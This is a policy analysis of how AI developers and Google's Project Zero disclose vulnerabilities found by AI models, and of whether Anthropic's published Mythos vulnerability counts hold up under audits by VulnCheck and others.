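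Google's Project Zero, which looks for zero-days in widely used software, did a lot to establish the 90-day deadline. Under its *90+30 policy*, a vendor has 90 days to release a fix. If it does, Google publishes the details 30 days after the fix, which gives users time to install it. If there is no fix by day 90, Google publishes anyway, although it may allow 14 more days if the vendor has one nearly ready. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets seven days instead of 90.

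Google's researchers had previously let vendors choose the disclosure date for over a decade. Google Project Zero (2019), in a guide it still updates, says that many fixes took more than six months during that time and some never came. Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 in the extra fortnight. Google published the remaining 60 without a fix. It has made only ten further exceptions, including for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, so vendors have good reason to take the deadline seriously. These are Google's figures about its own policy, but they fit the independent estimates that disclosure makes vendors patch faster.

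Publishing an unfixed flaw could also help attackers. Project Zero thinks the danger is slight, because it publishes few such flaws and because turning one of its reports into a real attack takes a lot of extra work. Both reasons are weaker for an AI developer in 2026, because it may have thousands of reports outstanding and models like its own can do much of the extra work.

In July 2025 Google began a trial of earlier announcements. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it now names the vendor, the product, the report date and the disclosure deadline, but gives no technical details. Willis (2025), who announced the trial for Project Zero, wrote that it should alert companies that build on the flawed software, because they are often slow to pass fixes on to their own users. Google's AI bug finder, Big Sleep, joined the trial. Willis expected the notices not to help attackers, which is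 probably right for a huge product such as Windows. But if the notice names a small library, an attacker with a capable AI model can use it to decide where to start looking.

The notices also let anyone see how long each vendor takes. On 3 November 2026, the list kept by Google Project Zero (2025) showed six flaws past the deadline and still unfixed. Five of them were in Google's own Android software and Pixel phones, and the oldest were more than four months late. Of the 44 reports still within the deadline, 33 concerned Apple, which competes with Google in phones. Google probably doesn't use disclosure mainly to embarrass its rivals, since it publishes its own missed deadlines in the same list, though the Apple figure alone could suggest bias.

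### The developers' own policies

Anthropic has so far used a 90-day disclosure deadline like Google's, but its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets much shorter deadlines for flaws the company reports from 1 January 2027. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no deadline.

| | Anthropic, from 2027 | OpenAI | Google Project Zero |
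|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline without a fix | 30 days if critical or high, otherwise 45 | None | 90 days |
| Extension on request | 14 days if the maintainer is making progress | Not needed | 14 days if a fix is nearly ready |
| Flaw already under attack | 7 days, perhaps 7 more | May publish at any time | 7 days, perhaps 3 more |
| Wait between fix and full details | Usually 30 days | Not specified | 30 days |
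| Disagreement with the maintainer | Usually accepts the maintainer's severity rating | May publish | Publishes the report with its own assessment if the maintainer refuses to fix the flaw |

All three companies decide for themselves when to make an exception. OpenAI normally publishes only with the maintainer's consent, but it may publish without it if, for example, the maintainer does not respond or OpenAI thinks publication is in the public interest. It also reserves the right to depart from its policy and states that nobody may rely on the policy.

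OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) calls the lack of a deadline "developer-friendly" and argues that AI will find more complex bugs, which may take longer to fix. This is considerate towards maintainers, but a deadline also puts pressure on the finder, because it sets a date when outsiders can read and judge the report. Under its own policy, OpenAI could announce 948 Linux exploits in November without ever saying when the evidence for the last of them will appear.

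Anthropic's new deadlines would make the evidence public sooner but add to maintainers' burden. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. But by then maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported to them, so the average presumably left out most of the slow cases. Some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. A 30-day deadline could therefore expose many unfixed flaws. The economic models also suggest that a firm that sells protection is not the ideal judge of how short a deadline should be. Anthropic promises to agree on a manageable pace with maintainers before sending them large batches of reports.

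It is also unclear how strictly Anthropic applies its deadlines. About three weeks after the dashboard opened, the security company VulnCheck pointed out that Anthropic had not disclosed ten findings that were past the 90-day limit, and that 168 more would reach it within a month. Anthropic has since published details of many overdue findings. VulnCheck also complained that the policy contradicted itself, and the new version has a similar problem. It says in one place that Anthropic aims to share details as soon as a patch is out, and in another that Anthropic waits 30 days after the patch before publishing "full technical details". Both can be true if the first release is only a summary, but outsiders cannot easily tell when Anthropic has broken its own rule.

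The policy covers only flaws that Anthropic discovers, so it does not apply to the 129,000 that Anthropic attributes to its partners, each of which decides what to do about its own.

OpenAI's policy also has a small commercial side. It specifies that flaws will be credited to "OpenAI Security Research - Aardvark", and Aardvark was the earlier name of OpenAI's product Codex Security. A maintainer who credits the finder in an advisory therefore also names the product. This is not improper, since security researchers have always wanted credit for their work, but few of them sell a product under the name being credited.

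### What a hash proves

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published hashes for many of the flaws it could not yet describe and promised to reveal the details after a fix.

Anthropic's dashboard uses the SHA-3-512 hash function, which turns a text of any length into a string of 512 binary digits. The same text always produces the same string, but changing a single comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that produce the same string.

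Suppose Anthropic finds a flaw in a web server in June, writes a report and posts the report's hash. In September, after the flaw is fixed, it publishes the report. Anyone who saved the hash in June can then hash the published report with the same function. If the two hashes match, the report existed in June, and Anthropic cannot have added a detail or changed a severity rating since.

A sceptic needs to have saved the hash, or to find someone who did. The hash ledger dates each entry, but Anthropic (2026) explains that these dates come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed or first listed the hash. Outsiders can therefore be sure of the text only as far back as the day they first saw the hash.

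A hash doesn't show whether the report behind it describes a critical flaw or a false alarm. If the report is later released and matches the hash, the match doesn't show that nobody else knew of the flaw, or that a model found it without much help. Those questions can't be answered until someone competent reads the report.

A developer could also post hashes of 1,000 doubtful reports and later reveal only the 50 that turned out well. Anthropic guards against this by keeping withdrawn entries in the ledger and marking them as such. But the ledger includes only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. On 2 November it had 7,349 entries, fewer than a fifth of the 37,966 candidates its models had flagged, and the hashes do not commit Anthropic to any total.

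In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) found something "fishy" in the data from Anthropic's May progress report and objected that Anthropic was asking readers to trust it. He was right that outsiders could not check the totals. Coordinated disclosure is part of the reason, but a developer can still explain exactly how it counts, or let an outsider audit the reports in confidence.

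### FFmpeg's volunteers against Google

In 2025 the volunteers who maintain FFmpeg, the video software used in Chrome, Firefox and YouTube, had a dispute with Google over flaws found by its Big Sleep tool. Google announced in early August that the tool had discovered about 20 flaws in open-source projects, including FFmpeg. FFmpeg already had a backlog. In *fuzzer and security issues*, a message to the project's mailing list, Michael (2025) counted 17 open vulnerabilities from an automated testing service, noted that fully AI-generated reports were now arriving as well, and named the stream of security issues as one reason the next version was late.

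The flaw that became famous was in code for playing video from *Rebel Assault II*, a 1995 game. It affected the first 10 to 20 frames, according to It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*. The volunteers fixed it. In late October they called the report "CVE slop" on social media and asked whether it was fair for trillion-dollar companies to search "people's hobby code" with AI and leave volunteers to fix the bugs. Slashdot's *FFmpeg To Google* (2025) summarises their demand that Google either fund the project or stop sending bugs.

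The flaw could still do harm even though the game was old, because an attacker can create a new file in an old format. JuliaLang's *JLSEC-2026-647* (2026), a security notice for users of the Julia programming language, describes how FFmpeg could release a block of memory and then write four bytes into it. This could happen while FFmpeg was checking what kind of file it had received, so the victim did not have to play the video. The notice rates the flaw 8.7 out of 10, which is high, but Jacobs's *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting* calls it "medium-impact". The severity ratings were quite different even though everyone agreed the flaw was real and the maintainers had already fixed it.

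FFmpeg's supporters argued that a rich company that finds a flaw should send a patch with the report, and that a stream of reports with deadlines would drive volunteers away. Nick Wellnhofer, who maintained libxml2, a component of all the major browsers, had complained of spending hours on security reports without pay, and he gave up the role. PiunikaWeb (2025) describes the opposing view that software as widely used as FFmpeg has to meet high standards whoever maintains it, and that attackers with similar AI tools would soon have found the flaws. Dan Lorenc of the security company Chainguard also defended Google, arguing that vulnerability information is a public good.

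Some of the anger came from a misunderstanding. Several accounts gave the impression that Google published vulnerabilities a week after reporting them, when it published only that it had reported them. FFmpeg's main complaint, that it was getting reports without patches, did not depend on this. Project Zero's guide says its researchers often suggest a patch, but the norms of coordinated disclosure do not settle who should write the fix.

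The two sides never formally settled the argument, but other developers could learn from it. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported on 8 April, the day after the Mythos announcement, that FFmpeg had thanked Anthropic for sending "real patches", which the volunteers thought looked human-written. The patches saved the volunteers work and won Anthropic public praise from a project known for mocking AI bug reports, so here the wish for good publicity probably led to better behaviour.

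Google later had a similar problem. TechSpot's *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026) reported in October that the company had temporarily stopped paying outsiders to report flaws in its open-source software because its staff could not keep up with the automated reports. Projects run by a few volunteers would presumably find it even harder to keep up.

### The confidentiality terms on Glasswing's partners

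FFmpeg objected to getting too many reports, while critics of Project Glasswing worried that people who needed to know about flaws would not hear of them. Anthropic's partners initially had to keep their findings inside the programme, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic said there had never been "a specific Glasswing NDA", teiss reports, but confirmed that the agreements contained confidentiality protections, which it said the partners had requested. It is plausible that they did, because a bank would not want the public to learn that it had found hundreds of holes in its own systems. The terms also suited Anthropic, because they discouraged the people with the most experience of Mythos from publicly disputing the company's claims.

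Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive to ask him to cancel the restriction. In the letter, reproduced in his office's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026), he gives the example of a large hospital that uses Mythos to find a flaw in common software. As he understood the terms, that hospital could not warn a smaller one that ran the same program. He asked OpenAI and other developers to make sure their customers could share such warnings.

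On 18 May Anthropic announced that it was loosening the terms, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026). Partners could now share findings, tools and code at their own discretion. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* lists the permitted recipients as other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, maintainers, the media and the public. Partners still had to follow the usual disclosure norms, such as allowing time for a patch.

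Gottheimer's office presented the change as a response to his letter, but Anthropic had started telling partners about it the week before. Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone's on notice* dates the letter to Monday, the day of the announcement. If that date is right, the letter came too late to cause the change. Competition may have contributed. OpenAI had launched Daybreak on 11 May, and Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos* noted that anyone could request a scan from OpenAI by filling in a short form.

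On the day of the announcement, the security chief of Cloudflare, one of the partners, wrote that Mythos Preview resembled other bug-finding models in many ways but could combine several minor flaws into one serious attack. That information is more useful to a buyer than a count of flaws. However, the new terms permit partners to speak but don't require them to. A partner with disappointing results might prefer to say nothing, especially if it wanted early access to the next model.

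### Laws on software flaws and AI safety

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. The reports go to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency rather than to the public.

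The reporting duty in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies only to a product's maker, even if someone else finds the flaw. If OpenAI finds a flaw in Chrome that nobody has exploited, the duty requires neither OpenAI nor Google to tell the authorities. From December 2027, the Act will also require a manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component of its product to tell the maintainer and share any fix it has developed. This requirement would have strengthened FFmpeg's argument against Google, whose browser includes FFmpeg's code.

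The EU's AI Act regulates the models themselves. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and they can show compliance by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Under the code, those risks include helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have signed it. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each such model and, in most cases, have independent evaluators test the model. They have to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

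Under the Act, the European Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and one ground is giving the Commission misleading information. A developer would therefore take a serious risk by telling the Commission something different from what it tells customers. But customers will not necessarily see what the Commission sees, and the code has no rule on how developers should count vulnerabilities in announcements.

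California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, comes closest to addressing the conflict of interest. It forbids frontier model developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. The wording covers companies that exaggerate a danger, although legislators were probably thinking of those that play one down.

The law's definitions leave out most of what developers publish about hacking. A catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. A false claim that a model can help a skilled criminal rob a bank would therefore probably fall outside the rule, as would a false count of flaws in web browsers. So would any statement about a model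 trained with less than 10²⁶ computing operations, however good it is at hacking. The law also exempts false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Only California's attorney general can seek the penalty under SB 53, which is at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic raised about 80,000 times that amount when it listed its shares. The bad publicity from a case would probably hurt a developer more than the fine. The law's other provisions may do more good. They require large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, describe the role of outside evaluators, and not punish employees who report serious dangers. Developers may redact passages to protect security or trade secrets, but they must give a reason and keep the full text for five years.

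New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The attorney general can sue them for false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Justice Department could challenge both states' laws, since a December 2025 executive order directed it to contest state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

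### Advertising and securities law

Older laws apply more broadly, to almost any factual claim that helps to sell something. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising, and it expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said that in independent testing the tool was right only 53% of the time on general text.

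A developer that misstated the true-positive rate of its scans in advertising could face a similar case. Literally true claims are harder to deal with. Anthropic labels its 37,966 findings as candidates and explains that most have not been checked. If a newspaper then reports them all as vulnerabilities, Anthropic benefits from a false impression it did not create. It is also unclear whether a technical report on a company's research blog counts as advertising, although ending with a link to the product probably makes it look more like advertising.

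Competitors can also sue over false advertising. In 2023 a federal appeals court let Enigma Software proceed with such a claim against Malwarebytes, a rival security company that had labelled Enigma's programs "malicious" and a "threat". The court found that those words were factual claims that could be tested, but treated the vaguer phrase "potentially unwanted program" as opinion. By the same reasoning, a court could probably examine a claim that one model finds more flaws than another on a named test, but not a prediction that AI will "reshape cybersecurity". AI developers may also be reluctant to sue each other over exaggerated warnings of danger when they publish such warnings themselves.

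Securities law has applied to more of Anthropic's statements since it listed its shares. If a prospectus contains a false statement that matters to investors, the company can be liable even for an honest mistake. For later statements, including blog posts, investors generally have to prove that the company lied or was reckless, and that the statement would have mattered to a reasonable investor. A false claim to be far ahead of every rival might affect the value of a $2 trillion company, but an error of a few hundred in a count of flaws would hardly matter.

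These laws do less to prevent understatement. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that investors can sue over an omission under the main anti-fraud rule only if it makes something else the company said misleading. Suppose a listed developer's test shows that its new model can break into hospital networks. If the developer publishes nothing about hacking, investors would have difficulty suing under that rule. They would have a much better case if it announced that the model did well in safety tests but left out the hospital result, so a cautious lawyer might advise the company to publish less.

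### Where the rules run out

The table sets the kinds of claims that developers make against the nearest rules.

| Claim | Nearest rules | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The model found a particular flaw in Chrome | Coordinated disclosure | How much of the work people did |
| The flaw is critical | Anthropic's policy of usually accepting the maintainer's rating | Ratings from the model itself, used in totals |
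| Partners found 129,000 flaws | Advertising and securities law | How to count, and whether anyone has to check |
| The model is far ahead of its rivals | False-advertising suits by competitors | Which test to use, and where opinion begins |
| The model could cause a catastrophe | SB 53, and the RAISE Act from 2027 | Attacks that people direct, and errors made in good faith |
| State-backed hackers misused the model | Incident reports to state authorities, in the gravest cases | Most campaigns, and access to the developer's logs |
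| No statement, after an alarming test | Reports to the EU's AI Office, and public summaries under SB 53 | How much of the result the public sees |

Disclosure norms work best for a single flaw, which a maintainer can confirm and whose details become public after a deadline. They barely cover totals, because researchers developed them when a finder had a few dozen flaws to report and no reason to publish a running count. A developer can follow every norm and still choose the stage of its process at which it counts flaws for its headline figure.

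Under Anthropic's disclosure policy, a maintainer who disagrees with the severity rating of a flaw will usually prevail, but no norm or law requires Anthropic to wait for maintainers' ratings before it publishes a total. In May 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found 6,202 high or critical flaws in open-source code. It stated that the ratings were the model's own estimates, so the announcement probably broke no rule.

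## Have the published vulnerability counts held up?

Most of the flaws that outsiders have checked were real, but many were less serious than Claude estimated. Only Anthropic and its partners can check the largest totals. Most of the evidence concerns Anthropic because it publishes counts for each stage of its process, including some that critics have used against it.

### The 198 checks behind "thousands" of zero-days

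*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the technical post that accompanied the April announcement, explained how Anthropic had arrived at "thousands" of serious flaws. Contractors manually reviewed 198 of the model's reports. They agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. If the rest were similar, the model would have found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones, though the team acknowledged that it could not be certain of this. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities, so the team could describe very few of them.

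The technology news site Tom's Hardware objected that Anthropic was extrapolating from only 198 reviews, but the main problem is how the reports were selected. If Anthropic had picked 198 at random, the true rate of agreement would very probably lie between 84% and 93%. But the team sent the flaws that looked most severe to its contractors first, so the 198 may not have been typical. They also came from a search that concentrated on memory errors, which an automatic tool can confirm by running the program and watching for a crash. This makes false alarms rare but gives little indication of how much damage an attacker could do.

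There were very few public records to check the claim against. In mid-April, VulnCheck found 75 CVE records that mentioned Anthropic, of which 40 credited its researchers and one explicitly credited Glasswing. The low number was not evidence against the company, because the announcement was recent and Anthropic was keeping unpatched flaws secret.

### From 23,019 candidates to 97 patches

On 22 May Anthropic published its first stage-by-stage breakdown of flaws in open-source software. The table combines Anthropic's figures for flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical with the totals for all severities reported in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026).

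| Stage, 22 May 2026 | Rated high or critical | All severities |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 6,202 | 23,019 |
| Assessed by people | 1,752 | 1,900 |
| Real | 1,587 | 1,726 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | Not given |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 1,596 |
| Patched | 75 | 97 |
| Public advisory | 65 | 88 |

The 75 patches amount to 1% of the 6,202 candidates or 14% of the 530 reports, so critics and defenders can cite very different patch rates. The 14% figure better measures how maintainers responded, because they could not patch flaws they had not heard about.

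Anthropic sent 1,129 of its 1,596 reports directly to maintainers who had asked for them, before anyone had assessed the flaws, so the reported flaws were not all drawn from the confirmed ones. Mythos Preview rated 175 of those 1,129 high or critical, so up to a third of the 530 "high or critical" reports relied on the model's own rating.

In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that contractors would validate every report before Anthropic sent it, and that the company would announce any change to this process in advance. Anthropic arguably did not break that promise by sending unchecked reports, since the maintainers had asked for them. But by May, unchecked reports made up 71% of the total, so the process described in April applied to only a minority of reports.

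### The projection of "nearly 3,900"

Anthropic also estimated how many serious flaws Mythos Preview had found in total. People had confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) of the 1,752 flaws they assessed as high or critical. Applying that rate to all 6,202 flaws gives about 3,870, which Anthropic described as "nearly 3,900".

Only 1,094 of those were confirmed. The other 2,780 or so come from assuming that the 4,450 unchecked flaws would do as well as the checked ones. The total changes a good deal if they do not:

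| Share of the unchecked flaws that prove high or critical | Total high or critical |
|---|---|
| 20% | about 1,980 |
| 40% | about 2,870 |
| 62.4% | about 3,870 |
| 80% | about 4,650 |

The unreviewed findings could well be less reliable, because reviewers tend to start with the most promising reports. By 2 November, according to Anthropic's dashboard, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and judged 6,009 (94.2%) real. If we subtract the May figures, about 96% of the 4,476 findings reviewed since then were real. The true-positive rate therefore rose as the firms reviewed more findings, whereas we would expect it to fall if Anthropic had sent them the best ones first. However, some of the later findings came from newer models, and the rate does not show how many of the real flaws were serious.

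The firms work for Anthropic. The category "real" is also broad enough to include duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. Anthropic calls the number of true positives "only" one proxy for impact and considers the number of patches more reliable.

We know much less about the flaws that Mythos Preview rated medium or low. By May, people had assessed only about 150 of the roughly 16,800. Nearly all of those 150 were real, but that is a very small sample to support any claim about 23,019 vulnerabilities. By November the number of unreviewed candidates had grown from 21,119 to 31,590, because Claude was finding candidates faster than the firms could check them.

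### Who decides what counts as severe

By May, people had assessed 1,752 apparently serious flaws. Of these, 165 were false alarms and 493 were real but only medium or low in severity, so overrated severity was about three times as common as a false alarm.

The rating comparison on the November dashboard looks more favorable than the May figure, but it covers only findings in the public ledger. Claude's rating exactly matched the outside firm's for 88% of the 1,868 findings compared. Of the 1,430 that Claude rated high or critical, the firms put 96% in one of those two grades. However, Anthropic gives priority to serious flaws when it decides what to report, so findings that a firm had downgraded were less likely to enter the ledger. The 1,868 are also fewer than a third of the findings the firms have reviewed, so the 96% does not replace the lower figure from May.

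Even in this favourable group, Claude overused the critical rating, giving it to 302 findings when the firms gave it to 189. The firms moved 57 findings down across the line between high and medium and 38 up, so the errors there nearly cancelled out.

Maintainers disagreed with Claude's severity ratings more than the firms did. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity looked at findings in the ledger that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. Garrity concluded that Claude overestimates severity.

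He is probably right, but to a lesser extent than the gap suggests. If Anthropic selects findings to report because Claude rated them highly, the selection will contain many of Claude's overestimates and few of its underestimates, even if Claude makes both equally often. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German check of VulnCheck's figures, advises developers to distrust any scanner that marks nine findings in ten as high or critical. That is sensible advice, but Claude's 91.5% is also a result of this selection. In May, Claude rated only 27% of all candidates high or critical.

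Anthropic explains that Claude rates a flaw before hearing from the maintainer and without seeing the project's own severity rules. A crash that matters in a web server may be harmless in a tool that people run only on their own files. Maintainers may also have reason to prefer a low rating, since a critical flaw means urgent work and some embarrassment. Garrity complains that Anthropic does not publish the CVSS details behind its ratings, so outsiders cannot tell where Claude and the maintainers disagree.

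The total depends heavily on who rates the flaws. Claude's ratings give 6,202 serious flaws in May, while the firms' ratings give about 3,870. If we remove false alarms at the May rate and assume maintainers would downgrade the rest as often as they did in Garrity's data, the total is about 3,150. That is still a large number for a few months of work, but it is about half the figure Anthropic announced.

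### VulnCheck's audits of the ledger

Garrity has followed the ledger since it opened. In June, he found only 27 fixed flaws in it, although Anthropic had announced 88 public advisories (Garrity, 2026, *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*). The ledger also omitted the one CVE named in Anthropic's April research, a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that is now on the dashboard. The table shows the ledger at his two later audits. The November figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

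| | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Ledger entries | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| – reported, not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| – not yet reported | 191 | 193 |
| – fixed | 202 | 217 |
| – withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| – duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 421 | 629 |

In September, Anthropic claimed a true-positive rate of 91.4%. Garrity doubted it because the ledger contained more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones. Withdrawals made up 9% of all entries, which would fit a rate of about 91%. But they made up 55% of the 447 entries that had been fixed or withdrawn, which would suggest that most of the findings were worthless.

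Both calculations are misleading. The 9% figure depends on counting every open report as a success. The 55% is a share of finished cases only, and false alarms are overrepresented among those because a false alarm can be over in a day while a patch may take months. Suppose Anthropic sends 100 reports, of which 90 are real. After a month it has withdrawn the 10 false ones, and maintainers have patched 8 of the real ones. Withdrawals are then 56% of the finished cases, even though only 10% of the reports were false.

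A withdrawal does not necessarily mean a false alarm. According to Anthropic's definitions, the company also withdraws an entry if the flaw was already known or if it edits the report, which produces a new hash. The true-positive rate covers only findings that outside firms reviewed, while the ledger also contains thousands that Anthropic sent without review. The ledger can't be used to confirm or refute the rate until many more cases have finished and Anthropic gives a reason for each withdrawal.

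Garrity's complaint that the totals do not match is stronger. In September the dashboard counted 421 patched flaws and 462 advisories, but the ledger marked only 202 flaws as fixed. The separate list of CVEs had 70 entries, while the main ledger listed 82 CVEs. For GitHub security advisories, the figures were 49 and 77. He suspected that Anthropic had compiled the ledger with AI and not reviewed it enough.

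Two months later, VulnCheck reported that Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings and "just 15" fixes. Anthropic's ledger does show 15 more entries marked as fixed, but the patch count on its dashboard rose by 208 over the same period. Cornelißen noticed that VulnCheck had used the lower figure. The two figures may differ because Anthropic waits for some time after a patch before it reveals a finding, which could delay changes to the ledger. The dashboard's count is harder to verify, though, because outsiders cannot see which flaws it includes.

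VulnCheck has a conflict of interest too. It sells clearer vulnerability records, so it benefits when the public ledger is confusing, and Garrity's posts end with an invitation to try its products. Most of its numbers match Anthropic's, and its harsh tone is a reason to check its conclusions rather than dismiss them. It also makes small mistakes, such as giving the number of duplicates as 1,654 in one place and 1,670 in another, when only 1,654 makes the ledger add up.

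Some errors would have made Anthropic look worse than it deserved. By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic's work through advisories, records of changes to Linux and other public sources, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 230 for its open-source programme. The two counts cover somewhat different things, but a company trying to inflate its record would be unlikely to have missed so many, so carelessness seems a better explanation than deliberate misreporting.

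The journalist Poireault added to the confusion by writing that 5,276 of the ledger's entries were "validated" as real and unique. That is only the number left after subtracting duplicates and withdrawals, and no outside party had checked most of those entries.

### The duplicates

The number of duplicates rose suddenly from 2 to 1,654. Anthropic says that many of the findings it had reported turned out to be the same flaw as another of its findings. It marked these as duplicates in the ledger and stopped counting them, which lowered three of its published totals but not the candidate total.

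Most of the duplicates probably came from reports that nobody had checked. On 8 October Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports, but by 2 November the dashboard showed 3,225. Removing the 1,654 duplicates would account for almost the whole difference. If so, about a third of the unchecked reports repeated another one, and maintainers had to find the duplicates themselves or wait for Anthropic to find them. The 31,590 candidates that the firms have not reviewed may include a similar share of duplicates, in which case the number of distinct flaws is well below the headline figure.

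Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the correction, which gave critics something new to cite against the company a few weeks after it announced its largest vulnerability count so far.

### Why maintainers have patched so few

Anthropic gave several reasons in May for the low number of patches. Most of the flaws were still within the 90 days Anthropic allows maintainers. Some maintainers fix flaws without publishing an advisory, so Anthropic has to use Claude to look for those fixes and probably misses some. Maintainers were also overloaded. Above all, people could not check and report flaws as fast as Claude found them.

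The first explanation was reasonable in May but is weaker now. By 2 November, all 1,596 reports sent before 22 May were more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those reports, about 60% would still have no known fix. Some have presumably turned out to be duplicates or false alarms, and others may have been fixed silently. By comparison, within 90 days software makers fixed about 85% of the flaws that Google's Project Zero reported to them. But many of those makers were large companies with paid security staff, whereas Anthropic sends far more reports, mostly to open-source projects.

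The shortage of human reviewers is real, since the number of unreviewed candidates rose by about 10,500 between May and November. But Anthropic decides how fast to scan and how many reviewers to hire, and it has plenty of money. Findings are also delayed after review. Of the 6,009 that the firms had confirmed by November, Anthropic had reported only 1,862 through that route. It attributes the delay to limited capacity, and some of the unreported findings were presumably duplicates.

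Delaying a report is also risky, because the longer Anthropic holds a finding, the more likely it is that someone else, possibly an attacker, will discover the same flaw. Garrity found 18 flaws in the September ledger that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them.

Checking more carefully before reporting might help, but the evidence is thin. Cornelißen's small project uses AI to look for flaws and checks each one before reporting it. He says it has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and that maintainers have fixed 80% of them. But he has a service to promote, and a programme with 120 findings can give each one far more attention than a programme with 37,966.

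### The 129,000 flaws that partners found

The open-source figures are a small part of the total that Anthropic announced on 6 October, which Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) put at more than 100,000 vulnerabilities. The 5,500 from Anthropic's own scans are consistent with the dashboard, which showed 6,009 confirmed findings a few weeks later, but they are only 4% of the total. The other 96% came from partners and has no ledger, no hashes and no public record of who verified each flaw. The partners presumably verified the flaws themselves, and they were well placed to do it because much of the code was their own. But they may have used different standards, with some counting every coding error a scan found and others counting only those an attacker could use.

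About a quarter of the flaws so far have been of high or critical severity, which is believable. In May, Cloudflare reported a similar share, with 400 serious flaws out of 2,000.

In the wording that The Hacker News quotes, Anthropic's "at least five times higher" could apply to either the 33,000 serious flaws or the whole total, so Anthropic expects either at least 165,000 serious flaws or over 670,000 flaws of all kinds.

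A multiplier of five would make sense if a fifth of the partners had answered Anthropic's survey and the rest had found as many flaws on average. But partners who had found a lot were probably more likely to answer than those who had hardly used the model and had little to report. If the other four-fifths had found half as many on average, the right multiplier would be three. Anthropic could make the estimate much easier to judge by publishing the number of partners who answered and the range of their answers. Without that information, the multiplier is little more than a guess, and the 129,000 figure is plausible but unaudited.

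### curl, Firefox and Cloudflare

Individual projects offer a better test because their own developers decided which findings were real. The most discouraging results come from curl, a data transfer program built into many other products. In May its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received a Mythos report with five findings labeled as confirmed. According to Garrity, three were false positives, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a low-severity vulnerability. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counts four false positives, apparently because it includes the ordinary bug. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced problems than earlier tools.

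Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own critical systems and considered Mythos Preview's false-positive rate better than that of human testers.

These results are consistent with each other. Firefox is a much larger program than curl, and curl's developers had used several AI scanners on it, so the easier flaws were already gone. Mozilla and Cloudflare also ran the model on their own code and could direct it to the parts that worried them. A fix is strong evidence that a finding was worth acting on, so Mozilla's 271 is the most convincing of the large numbers. It is less clear how much of the tenfold increase came from the better model, because Mozilla may also have searched longer or spent more.

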